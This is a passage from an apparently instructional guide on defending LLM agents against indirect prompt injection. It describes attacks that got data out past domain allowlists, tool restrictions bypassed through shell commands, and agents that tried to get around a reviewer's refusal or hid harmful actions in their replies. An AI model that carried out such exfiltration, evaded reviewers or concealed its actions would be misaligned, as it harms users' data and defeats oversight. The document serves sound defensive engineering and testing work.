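| Reads tickets and issues refunds, with no records or email | Only untrusted content | All three, if the payment system counts as sensitive | Refunds |
| Reads suppliers' pages and purchase histories, and advises staff | No external communication | A and B | Sales |

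A team can also satisfy the Rule of Two on paper by adding human approval. Meta warns that users may confirm warnings blindly, and an experiment reported by Willison suggests that this is common. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic published the result in support of its own automatic alternative to these prompts, and people may be less careful in a paid test than with their own files. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a busy employee's approval blocks the path from untrusted text to a harmful action.

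Neither check can show that a team has solved the problem. Even after the shop limits look-ups, recipients and refunds, the support agent still reads untrusted tickets, sees private data and sends email. The checks help a team decide which designs need a full trace.

### Common mistakes

Developers often restrict an agent to a list of approved domains and then treat everything at those domains as safe. In January 2026, the security company Prompt Armor got around such a list in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent. The list included Anthropic's own API, where any customer can store files. The hostile text contained an API key for the attacker's account, so the agent uploaded the user's files to that account, where the attacker could collect them.

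Google's coding tool Antigravity made this even easier in 2025, because its default list included a public website built to record incoming requests. Domains can also change hands. Salesforce had restricted where its interface could load images from, but one of the trusted domains had expired, and the researchers behind ForcedLeak registered it. Before approving a domain, an engineer should find out who can receive data there, and someone has to check again later.

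Another mistake is to label internal data safe, because where a company stores text doesn't show who wrote it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) proposes a defence that divides an agent's reading tools into trusted and untrusted ones. In its example of an email assistant, the tools that read emails and attachments are untrusted, but those that fetch contacts and drafts are trusted because the email program manages that data itself. That trust may be justified in a program where the user types every contact by hand, but in many others, a contact's name comes from whatever the sender entered, and a draft reply quotes the message it answers.

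Engineers can also wrongly assume that an internal destination, such as the user's own inbox, is safe because the user already has access to the data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user without approval, and those emails could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened such an email, the request for the image could give an attacker a link that downloaded the user's files without a login.

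The Copilot Cowork case also shows why engineers shouldn't review tools one at a time. Sending an email to oneself and displaying an image are both ordinary actions, but together they leaked data. In Antigravity, the project's settings blocked one tool from opening a file of secret keys. The restriction applied only to that tool, so the model read the file with a shell command and then used the browser tool to send the contents away.

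A chain of tool calls can leak data even if the user wanted every step. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. The agent reads the application's data, writes the report and sends it to the right person, but the report contains sensitive data that the teammate shouldn't see. An engineer has to follow the data from the call that reads it to the call that sends it, because checking each call against the user's request wouldn't reveal the leak.

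To find longer chains, engineers should treat every place where an agent can store text, including memory, files, ticket notes and database fields, as both a sink and a source. They should keep drawing until no new paths appear, even if a path leads into another team's agent. Suppose the shop's purchasing department builds an agent that reads closed tickets and emails suppliers a weekly summary of faulty products. Nobody has changed the support agent, but the paragraph in ticket 4417 can now reach a second email tool, where none of the support agent's limits apply.

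## Which defences to teach and what each leaves open

The shop can try to block the attack at several points between the hostile paragraph in ticket 4417 and the email that leaks a customer's record. It can choose a model that is less likely to obey the paragraph, cut the ticket down before the model reads it, or check each tool call before running it. It can also keep the ticket away from the model that chooses the calls, or limit what the calls can do. These defences require very different amounts of resources, and each leaves some attacks possible.

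### Warnings, delimiters and training

The simplest defence is to tell the model, in its standing instructions, to treat tickets as information and ignore any orders in them. Delimiters support this instruction by marking where the ticket's text begins and ends. Some developers also repeat the employee's request after each tool output, to remind the model whose task it is doing. All three defences act at the point where the model might mistake the injected paragraph for an instruction, and they add only a few tokens.

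Adding delimiters and repeating the user's request both help less than developers might hope. Yu and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks, using the attack wording that worked best. Against gpt-oss-120b, the attack succeeded 26.5% of the time with no defence, 23.3% with delimiters, and 14.8% when the user's request was repeated. With two other open models, between 11.8% and 25.1% of attacks still succeeded despite these defences.

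The engineering notes *LLM Safety and Guardrails (OWASP LLM Top 10, Prompt Injection, PII, Jailbreaks)* report a much better figure for spotlighting, Microsoft's name for marking untrusted text. They say it cut attack success from over 50% to below 2% on GPT models. Spotlighting includes stronger kinds of marking than delimiters, such as encoding the untrusted text, so the two results may both be right. The 2% figure is not evidence that putting brackets around a ticket works as well.

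Companies that make models can go further and train them to follow the ranking. Wallace and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and called it the "instruction hierarchy". The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool output. The training examples include conflicts between lower-ranked and higher-ranked text, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked text. It should still act on lower-ranked text that fits the task. Yu and colleagues describe a related method called StruQ, which uses a special separator for data and trains the model to distinguish the data from instructions.

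OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model learns to resist injections from an automated attacker called GPT-Red while still finishing the legitimate task. A developer benefits from such training by choosing the model, without changing the harness.

But the ranking applies to channels, so the complaint about the late parcel and the paragraph below it have the same rank. The model still has to judge which sentences go beyond what a customer may decide, and training can make that judgement more reliable but can't guarantee it.

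### What the newest system cards report

A system card is a company's report on its safety tests of a new model. Recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI include results from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions in a paper co-written by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

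Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, performed about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but the card's summary gives no rates. The figures for Opus 5, released in July, are therefore the best guide to it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the Gray Swan results from the Opus 5 card, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the browser result. VentureBeat took the figures for the earlier Opus 4.8 from that model's May 2026 card.

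| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own automated attacks, indirect injection only | 0.21%, against 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards enabled | 1,810 selected Gray Swan attacks on coding, computer use and other tool use | 8.5% within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection | 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, against 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |
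| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents in 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking on | Browser agents | 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, 0.5% with them |

"Within 15 attempts" means that the attacker gets 15 tries at a scenario and needs only one success.

A trainer should compare models' Gray Swan results only within one company's card. GPT-5.6 Sol is listed at 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the attacks or the settings must differ. Astra's 8.5% in OpenAI's card and Opus 5's 2.0% in Anthropic's therefore don't show that Claude is four times as safe. The gap between companies is still large within Anthropic's card, where attacks on the best model from another maker, Meta's Muse Spark, succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases.

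OpenAI's internal result warrants more caution than the external one because the attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses to train its models. Astra may therefore have been trained on attacks similar to those in the test. Still, the external attacks also succeeded less than a third as often against Astra as against its predecessor.

Another test in the Astra card resembles an injection hidden in an unexpected place. An agent doing an ordinary browsing task came across a simulated message board, where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so neither figure should be taken as a rate for ordinary use.

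In the Opus 4.8 row, safeguards outside the model cut successful attempts from 31.5% to 0.5%. A developer who buys access to the model and builds their own harness may not get the same safeguards, so a result from Anthropic's own browser product may not carry over to a support agent.

Cheaper models are catching up at resisting injection, but unevenly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. It was still less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its graphical interface. This weakness matters less to the shop, because its agent doesn't use a graphical interface.

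Resisting injection also differs from refusing a user's harmful request. In coding and computer-use tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic evaluated. An engineer who reads only that a model is "safer" could easily miss this difference.

Choosing one of the more resistant models is an easy improvement for the support agent. The shop still doesn't know how often that model would follow instructions in a paragraph like the one in ticket 4417, because these tests used different agents, tools and attacks.

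### Reducing a tool output to what the task needs

Yu and colleagues propose a defence called tool result parsing, which sits between the tool and the agent's context. It aims to remove injected instructions before the model receives them, so that the model can't follow them.

Before the agent calls a tool, the defence prompts a language model to specify what data the tool should return, in what format and within what limits. For example, an age might have to be a number from 0 to 120. After the tool runs, the language model extracts only the data that fits this description, and the harness passes the extract to the agent. For read_ticket, the description might cover an order number, the kind of problem and the remedy the customer wants. The paragraph about a second customer fits none of these, so the agent would not see it.

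This fails when the task needs a long passage of free text, such as an email the user wants summarised. For that case, Yu and colleagues add a second module that shows the text to a language model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If it does, the harness can reject the text or have the model remove the part that triggered the call.

The two modules together stopped nearly every attack but also reduced how much work the agents finished. The table shows results for the most effective attack wording.

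| Model | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with the defence | Successful attacks, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% and 48.5% | 26.5% and 0.5% |
| llama-3.1-70b | 49.5% and 28.9% | 22.2% and 0.0% |
| qwen3-32b | 83.5% and 45.4% | 29.8% and 0.1% |

With both modules, qwen3-32b completed barely half the tasks it had completed without them, a loss few development teams would accept. The second module caused much of this loss because it often misclassified normal data as a trigger and removed something essential. With parsing alone, and with the whole conversation available to the parser, qwen3-32b still completed 72.2% of its tasks. Its attack success rate was 0.69%, but this average includes runs with no attack, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. Yu and colleagues found that stronger reasoning made the parsing more accurate but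 the second module more error-prone. All three models are well behind the current best, so the effect on a newer model's task completion is unknown.

The second module would work badly for the support agent. A legitimate ticket can ask for a refund, and a model that reads it with access to the tools may well call issue_refund. The module would then treat an ordinary complaint as an attack.

Parsing alone suits it better, especially if ordinary code checks the result. Code can verify that an order number contains only digits and that the problem type comes from a fixed list. But a language model still does the extracting, so it reads the hostile paragraph. A vague description of what to extract, such as "anything else the case requires", would let the paragraph through.

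A value can also be false even when its format is correct. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a doctor, but an attacker has planted a false email address for that doctor. The agent calls the right tool with a correctly formatted address, and the money goes to the attacker. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't stop this. A ticket containing another customer's order number would cause the same problem.

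### Asking what caused a call

A defence can also stop the attack after the model has followed the injected paragraph, by blocking the tool call before the harness runs it. AttriGuard (He et al., 2026) does this by testing whether the agent would have made the same call without the instructions in the tool outputs.

Suppose the agent has read ticket 4417 and now asks for the second customer's record. AttriGuard holds the call and replays the step with a rewritten ticket, which keeps the facts but weakens anything that works as a command. If the agent then asks for the record of the ticket's author, AttriGuard blocks the original call because it depended on the attacker's wording. If the employee's own request supports a call, the agent should still make it after the ticket is rewritten.

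He and colleagues had to solve three problems to make the comparison fair.

- A second run could drift away from the first for harmless reasons. AttriGuard therefore gives the replay the original history of calls, so that only the rewriting differs.
- A light rewrite may leave the attack working, while a heavy one may remove facts the agent needs. AttriGuard produces several versions of increasing strength.
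- A model seldom writes exactly the same thing twice. AttriGuard compares what the calls would do, so a reworded email can pass but a changed recipient should not.

AttriGuard's designers tested it with four language models and two benchmarks, against 13 other defences. Fixed attacks never succeeded against it, but the agents completed about 3% less of their ordinary work and token use roughly doubled. Defences that catch fixed attacks often fail once attackers adapt to them. With Gemini 2.5, adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences that had done well on fixed attacks. These results come from the designers themselves, who say that AttriGuard offers no proof of safety.

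The method would be harder to apply to the support agent than to an office task with a precise request. "Deal with this ticket" is a vague instruction, and the legitimate reason for a refund is in the ticket itself. If the rewriting weakens the customer's request for a refund, the method may block honest refunds along with dishonest ones. If it leaves the request intact, a made-up story about a cracked kettle still counts as evidence. He and colleagues also exclude attacks that succeed through the agent's text without a tool call, so AttriGuard isn't meant to catch a false statement in the agent's report to the employee.

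Products already use a simpler check, in which a second model judges an action before it happens. Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, uses a second model to check certain commands that would run outside a sandbox (an isolated area with restricted access). If the second model judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything similar. Anthropic has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

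An agent may keep trying after a reviewer blocks an action. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where Auto-review had just refused an action, and in 5% of runs the agent tried to get around the refusal. Nearly all of those attempts repeated a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs the agent exploited gaps in a review system that OpenAI had deliberately misconfigured. Astra made no such attempts. An engineer who adds a reviewer should test what the agent does after a refusal and make sure it can't perform the blocked action another way.

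### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

In all the defences so far, the same model reads the ticket and chooses the calls. An engineer can instead design the agent so that the model choosing the calls never receives the ticket. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., June 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any action that matters.

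| Pattern | How it works | What it would mean for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees what they return | The agent can send a standard reply on request but can't react to a complaint |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of calls before it reads any tool output | The ticket can't add a refund that the plan didn't include |
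| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer | One ticket can't affect how the agent sorts the others |
| Two models | A model without tools reads untrusted text, and a model with tools never sees that text | The model that calls get_customer never reads the complaint |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program for the task before reading any untrusted text | The steps for handling the ticket exist before anyone opens it |
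| Context minimisation | The harness removes text from the context once the agent no longer needs it | The model that writes the email sees the decision but not the ticket |

Planning first would still allow the attack in ticket 4417 if the plan lists only the tools, because that attack changes whose record the agent fetches without changing which tools it uses. Engineers tend to like this defence because it sounds as though it must stop an attacker from changing what the agent does.

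The two-model arrangement, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, has a similar gap. The model with tools refers to untrusted text by a label, such as "the customer number from the ticket", and the harness fills in the real value when it runs the call. The model with tools never reads the paragraph in the ticket, so it can't follow instructions there. But the paragraph can still cause the other model, which has no tools, to return the second customer's number. The model with tools would then use that number without seeing it, and the shop would leak the record.

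A system called CaMeL closes this gap by keeping track of where every value came from. For ticket 4417, it would work like this.

1. One model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program: read the ticket, extract the problem, fetch the customer's record, decide on a refund, and send a reply.
2. The harness runs the program. When a step requires someone to understand the complaint, it hands the ticket to a second model that has no tools.
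3. The harness attaches a note to each value, recording its source and who may see it. A customer number from the login system and a customer number from the ticket's text get different notes.
4. Before each call, ordinary code compares the notes with the shop's rules. The rules might require the number in get_customer to come from the login system, and allow a record to go only to the person it describes.

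Even if the second model obeys the paragraph completely and returns the other customer's number, the call fails because the number is marked as coming from the ticket's text. Like the parameterised queries that web engineers trust, this protection works without anyone having to recognise hostile text, and an engineer can check it by reading code.

CaMeL makes an agent less flexible. In He and colleagues' experiments, it stopped every fixed attack, but completed about 20% less ordinary work than an undefended agent and used about five times as many tokens. They were promoting a rival defence, so they had no reason to show CaMeL at its best, but their explanation is plausible. A program written before the ticket is read can't allow for a customer who mentions in the last line that the parcel has turned up. The shop's tickets may be repetitive enough for this to matter less than it does for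 a general office assistant.

Someone also has to write the rules, and a rule that is too loose lets the attack through. Even good rules leave the ticket's author some influence. The second model still relies on the customer's account to label the kettle as cracked on arrival, and the program will act on that label.

There is little public evidence that companies have built these designs into their products. The clearest lead is Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a way to prevent indirect injection through information flow control (tracking where data came from and where it may go). PYMNTS credits Microsoft with developing FIDES but doesn't show that customers rely on it. The protections that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for their coding agents are mostly reviewers and sandboxes. A trainer can teach separation as a sound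 design, but engineers will probably have to build it themselves.

### Narrowing the tools

An engineer can take the most dangerous choices away from the model without any of this machinery, by building the permissions identified in the previous section's trace into the tools themselves. The model then has fewer values to get wrong.

| Tool | What the model chooses at present | What it chooses after narrowing |
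|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | The ticket number | Nothing, because the harness supplies the ticket the employee assigned |
| get_customer | The customer | Nothing, because the harness supplies the verified account behind the ticket |
| send_email | The recipient and the message | The message |
| issue_refund | The customer, the order and the amount | One of that customer's orders, and an amount up to the cap |

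If get_customer accepts no customer number, injected text that names another customer can't make the tool look up that customer. This protection holds whatever the model has read. Developers often rely instead on a standing instruction to look up only the ticket's author, which the model might not follow.

The harness's database credential should also be narrow. If it opens every record, one mistake in the harness exposes them all. The harness can instead request a short-lived credential for each ticket, valid only for the record of the person who opened the ticket. The database then refuses requests for any other record, including requests from tools added later.

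These limits on the agent's permissions interrupt the attack at its last step, execution. How much they hinder the agent depends on how often legitimate tasks need wider permissions. For example, a complaint about a gift may involve both the buyer and the recipient, and an agent with narrower permissions would have to hand it to an employee. The shop can count such tickets before deciding whether to limit the agent.

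Blockchain News reports that OpenAI uses the same comparison for its own products, likening ChatGPT to a support representative who can issue refunds, but whose employer's systems cap the amount and flag suspicious patterns. The representative may still be deceived into issuing a refund below the cap, and the agent may likewise be deceived into misusing the actions its limits allow. Those limits also leave the model to write the text of every email.

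### Human approval, including approval by habit

Many teams require a person to approve actions they can't restrict any further. Like a permission check, approval happens just before the action runs, but its strength depends on what the person sees and who decides when to ask.

In some products the model decides when to ask for the user's approval. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when to stop and ask, for instance before a purchase. The company tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. The results show how much such a policy can achieve, although these weren't injection tests. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of leaking data didn't improve (4.3% without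 the policy and 4.5% with it).

A model that treats injected text as part of its task may not request approval before acting on it, so a rule in the harness's ordinary code should determine when approval is necessary. OpenAI's Safe Url is a safeguard of this kind. According to Blockchain News, it detects when an agent is about to send sensitive data from a conversation to a third party, and blocks the transfer unless the user sees exactly what would be sent and confirms it.

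For ticket 4417, the wording of the approval prompt matters a great deal. An employee who sees "Send reply to the customer?" will agree, as would most careful people, because the task is to reply to the customer. A useful prompt would be "This email contains the address of a customer who did not open this ticket." The harness can produce that warning only if it can identify whose record is in the message, and in that case it could refuse to send the email, which is usually better.

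People also stop reading approval prompts that are nearly always harmless, which may be why most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through. The shop handles 200 tickets a day, so an employee who checked every outgoing email for one minute would spend three hours and twenty minutes a day on approvals. The employee probably won't keep that up for long, and after a month in which every email was fine, will probably approve them without reading.

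The remedy is to request approval rarely. If the harness sends ordinary replies automatically and requests approval only for refunds above the cap, the employee might see ten requests a day and have time to open the order behind each one. Approval then handles exceptions to a limit, whereas a team that uses it instead of limits mostly shifts the blame to the employee.

### Whether better models will be enough

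The system cards have revived an old disagreement. Some people expect model training to reduce injection to a risk that companies can accept, while others trust only limits that still work when the model follows an injected instruction.

Recent news supports the optimists. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a comment recorded by Willison (2026), and found this more exciting than any of its other scores. About eight months earlier, in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Anthropic had set the goal of building agents that can handle high-value tasks without significant risk from injection, and had called injection "far from a solved problem". Progress since then has been fast, and the attacks of 2023 are now a badly outdated guide to today's models.

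Sceptics reply that a low attack success rate isn't a security boundary. According to the Decoder article that reports the zero for Opus 5, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C's argument from the previous sections also applies, because better-trained models still read instructions and data as one sequence. New tests keep finding gaps too. PromptArmor, the security company that attacked Claude Cowork, claims in *FrontierBreach* to have succeeded against leading models from every provider, using long, complicated business tasks. The company has a commercial interest in that finding, and a benchmark built to produce successful attacks can't show how common they are.

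Much of the disagreement is about how much harm a successful attack can do. If the 0.2% rate for a single attempt on Opus 5 also held for hostile tickets, which nobody has tested, an attacker who submitted 1,000 tickets would expect about two successes. The shop can tolerate that if each success costs it a 50-dollar refund. With the original get_customer, a single success could expose any record the agent could be manipulated into fetching, and the attacker can keep sending tickets.

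The optimists are right that limits in the harness can enforce only what someone can write down as a rule, which sceptics tend to overlook. No cap or fixed recipient will stop a supplier's product page from swaying the agent's recommendation, or keep an insulting sentence out of a reply. A model with better judgement is the main hope against such attacks, so a company whose agent mostly gives advice should choose its model carefully.

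The companies combine defences. Anthropic uses classifiers and a sandbox even with its most resistant models, and OpenAI added Safe Url as a backup for when its safety training fails.

A course with limited time should start with narrowed tools and credentials. They stop the leak in ticket 4417 completely, they don't require a research system, and an engineer can confirm them by reading the code. The course should cover separation next, for agents that need wider permissions than the shop's agent. Engineers should learn about parsing, call checks and resistant models as ways to make the remaining attacks rarer, and should know what harm is still possible when each one fails.

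## How to test an agent with planted instructions

An engineer can check a narrowed tool by reading its code. But to find out how often the model will follow planted instructions, the team has to run the agent on tickets that contain them and count how many times it follows them.

### Setting up the test

The team starts by making an isolated copy of the support agent. The copy keeps the live agent's model, standing instructions, tool descriptions and harness, because a change to any of them could change the result. Everything behind the tools is fake. The tickets and records describe invented customers, send_email logs each message instead of sending it but still returns "done", and issue_refund pays from a dummy account. The copy holds no live passwords or keys, and the network lets it reach only the model's provider.

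An agent that runs commands also needs to be tested on a disposable machine. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes giving an agent a command line inside a container, an isolated environment that stood in for the user's computer, and planting an instruction to download and run a program. Planting text in the live system would be quicker but risky, because other agents may read the same tickets.

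Next, the team chooses a marker action, a harmless act that the agent has no reason to perform unless it follows the planted text. For the support agent, the test database could include an invented customer who has never opened a ticket and whose record contains a unique code. The planted paragraph contains an instruction to include that customer's record in the reply. If the log contains a look-up of that customer or an email with the code, the agent has followed the instruction. For refunds, the marker could be a refund of an odd amount, such as $3.17, on an order that no ticket mentions.

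The marker should look to the model like the harm the team is worried about, because a model might add a meaningless word to an email on request but refuse to send anyone's personal details. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *AgentDojo* that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. The team can use an invented personal record as the marker, since it looks real to the model but harms nobody if it leaks.

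The agent must also be able to perform the marker action. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write hostile instructions, and about 30% of them lacked a detail that the tool required, such as the currency of a trade. An agent would have stopped to ask for the missing detail, and the researchers would have mistaken that for resistance. A tester can rule this out by first typing the marker request as an ordinary employee and checking that the agent carries it out.

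The team then plants text in each source that it found by tracing. For the support agent, these include the complaint, the subject line, the names of attached files and the gift message in a customer's record. Testers should use one source at a time, so that they know which one let an attack succeed. They should also leave the surrounding facts intact. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows an AgentDojo case in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text had replaced the bill's details, so no agent could have paid it.

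Debenedetti and colleagues found that planted text worked best near the end of a tool output, so a tester who always puts it first may overestimate how well the agent resists it.

Every planted ticket also needs a clean run, in which the agent handles the same ticket without the planted text. If the marker action appears in a clean run, it's a bad marker. If the agent can't finish the clean ticket, its failure on the planted one isn't evidence about the attack. Models' behavior varies from run to run, so the team should repeat the clean runs as well. Testers should restore the database and clear any memory before each run, except when they are testing memory itself, which requires a second session.

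### What to count

Testers should always look for the marker in the log of tool calls, because the agent's final reply can omit a leak. In the attack on ticket 4417, for example, the agent leaks a record and then truthfully reports that it has answered the ticket.

In *Silent Egress*, checks on an agent's reply missed 95% of the leaks caused by a planted instruction. The agent, built on the small model qwen2.5:7b, had to summarise a web page whose hidden description contained an instruction to send out a secret. It sent the secret in about 89% of 480 runs. That rate is a poor guide to today's agents, because the model was weak and the researchers had put the secret directly in its context. But stronger models can also hide what they have done. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a program check the agent's actions and a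 language model judge its replies. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action, its reply showed no sign of it in about 53% of cases, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The log should show both the call that the model requested and what the harness did with it. If the model requests the marker customer's record and the harness blocks the call, the attack failed only because of the harness. The team needs to know this before anyone loosens that limit. An engineer can test the limit without planted text, as with any other code, by sending the harness a forbidden call directly and checking that it is blocked.

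Some attacks do harm through what the agent writes, such as an abusive email or a biased recommendation, and a program that checks for a particular tool call won't detect them. Testers could ask another language model to judge the text, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. Dziemian and colleagues reduced that risk by removing the attacker's text from the transcript before the judging model read it. Whoever judges the text has to read all of it. In one run described in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.6 refused a direct request for a password and later wrote the same password into an explanation.

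The team must also measure whether the agent finishes the employee's task, since an agent that refused every ticket would have a perfect security score. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that, under attack, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 60.9% of AgentDojo's tasks, while one with an injection detector completed 32.0%. Task completion and security are separate measurements, because an agent can finish the employee's task and also carry out the attacker's instructions in the same run.

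| | Employee's task completed | Employee's task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| No marker action | The agent did its job despite the planted text | The text disrupted the agent, or the agent would have failed anyway, which the clean run can show |
| Marker action | The employee sees a finished ticket and gets no warning | The attacker's task displaced the employee's |

### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

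Researchers have built public tests on the same principles. A team can use these tests as templates for its own or to compare language models.

AgentDojo has four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. In each, the agent has tools to read and change invented data, such as an inbox or a calendar. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and combined every task with every goal in the same setting. This gave 629 cases: 40 × 6 for the workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking. *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 cases in a later version, with 560 for the workspace and the same numbers as before for the other settings.

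In one AgentDojo banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while the planted goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker. The agent chooses its own tool calls. One function then checks whether it paid the bill and another checks whether the attacker got the money, mainly by comparing the bank's data before and after the run. AgentDojo reports how often the agent completes the user's tasks without an attack, how often it completes them under attack, and how often it achieves the attacker's goals.

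InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, is a simpler test that pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 hostile instructions, giving 1,054 cases. Each case starts as if the agent had already called the right tool, and the test gives the agent that tool's output, so the agent doesn't have to find the hostile text. For example, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step is to book it. For the 32 instructions that aim to steal data, GPT-4 simulates the tool that returns the data, and the attack succeeds only if the agent then sends that data on.

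| | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Works through a whole task with simulated applications | Responds to one prepared tool output |
| What decides success for the attacker | The state of the data after the run | The agent's next tool call, or next two |
| Whether it checks the user's task | Yes, with and without an attack | No |

Neither test resembles the support agent's work very closely. In ticket 4417, the attacker could reach the goal with tools that the user's task already required, but this was true of only 17% of AgentDojo's original cases. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) also points out that in such benchmarks the agent's steps usually follow from the user's first request. The support agent has to read the ticket to decide what to do.

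Researchers still use AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and *RAISED* (2026) runs them side by side, but their first published scores are out of date. In 2024, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents, and InjecAgent's in 24% against an agent built on GPT-4. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo's tasks and found that attacks planted in tool outputs succeeded 37.5% of the time on average. The rate was 8.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 54.9% for GPT-4.1. Several of the 13 models are old, so these results are better evidence of how much models differ than of how the newest ones perform.

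### The public competition

A fixed test contains only the attacks that its makers thought of. Dziemian and colleagues instead ran a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes to find new ones. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2% of attempts, and at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

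In most scenarios, an attempt counts as successful in these rates only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action about 16% of the time, roughly twice its official rate. A team that checks only for the harmful tool call should therefore expect higher rates than the competition's for the same behaviour.

In other ways, the competition made attacks easier than usual. Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call they had to cause. The organisers asked companies to switch off their additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. All 13 models are now at least a generation old, but *AutoPI* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use the competition's benchmark in their own reports.

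Although 99.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 failed, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in all 37. For a company with one agent, the share of scenarios broken is more worrying than the share of attempts that succeeded, because an attacker needs only one attack that works on that agent.

### What a success rate can show

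The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. If the team makes 300 attempts and the marker action never appears, the measured rate is zero, but the true rate could still be about 1%.

To see why, let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and assume for now that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance that all n attempts fail is then:

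(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% failure rate, the chance that it passes all 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At 95% confidence, a test with no failures rules out only the rates that would produce that result less than 5% of the time, so it does not rule out a rate just below 1%. For larger tests with no failures, the highest rate not ruled out is about 3/n, where n is the number of trials.

| Attempts without a success | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence |
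|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% rate may sound reassuring, but an attacker can try more than once. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The shop receives 100 tickets in half a day.

The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't, so the true chance of at least one success can be higher or lower. Suppose an attacker has 100 possible wordings, of which one always works and the other 99 never do. A wording picked at random has a 1% chance of success. Sending that same wording 100 times leaves the chance at 1%, while sending each of the 100 wordings once is certain to succeed.

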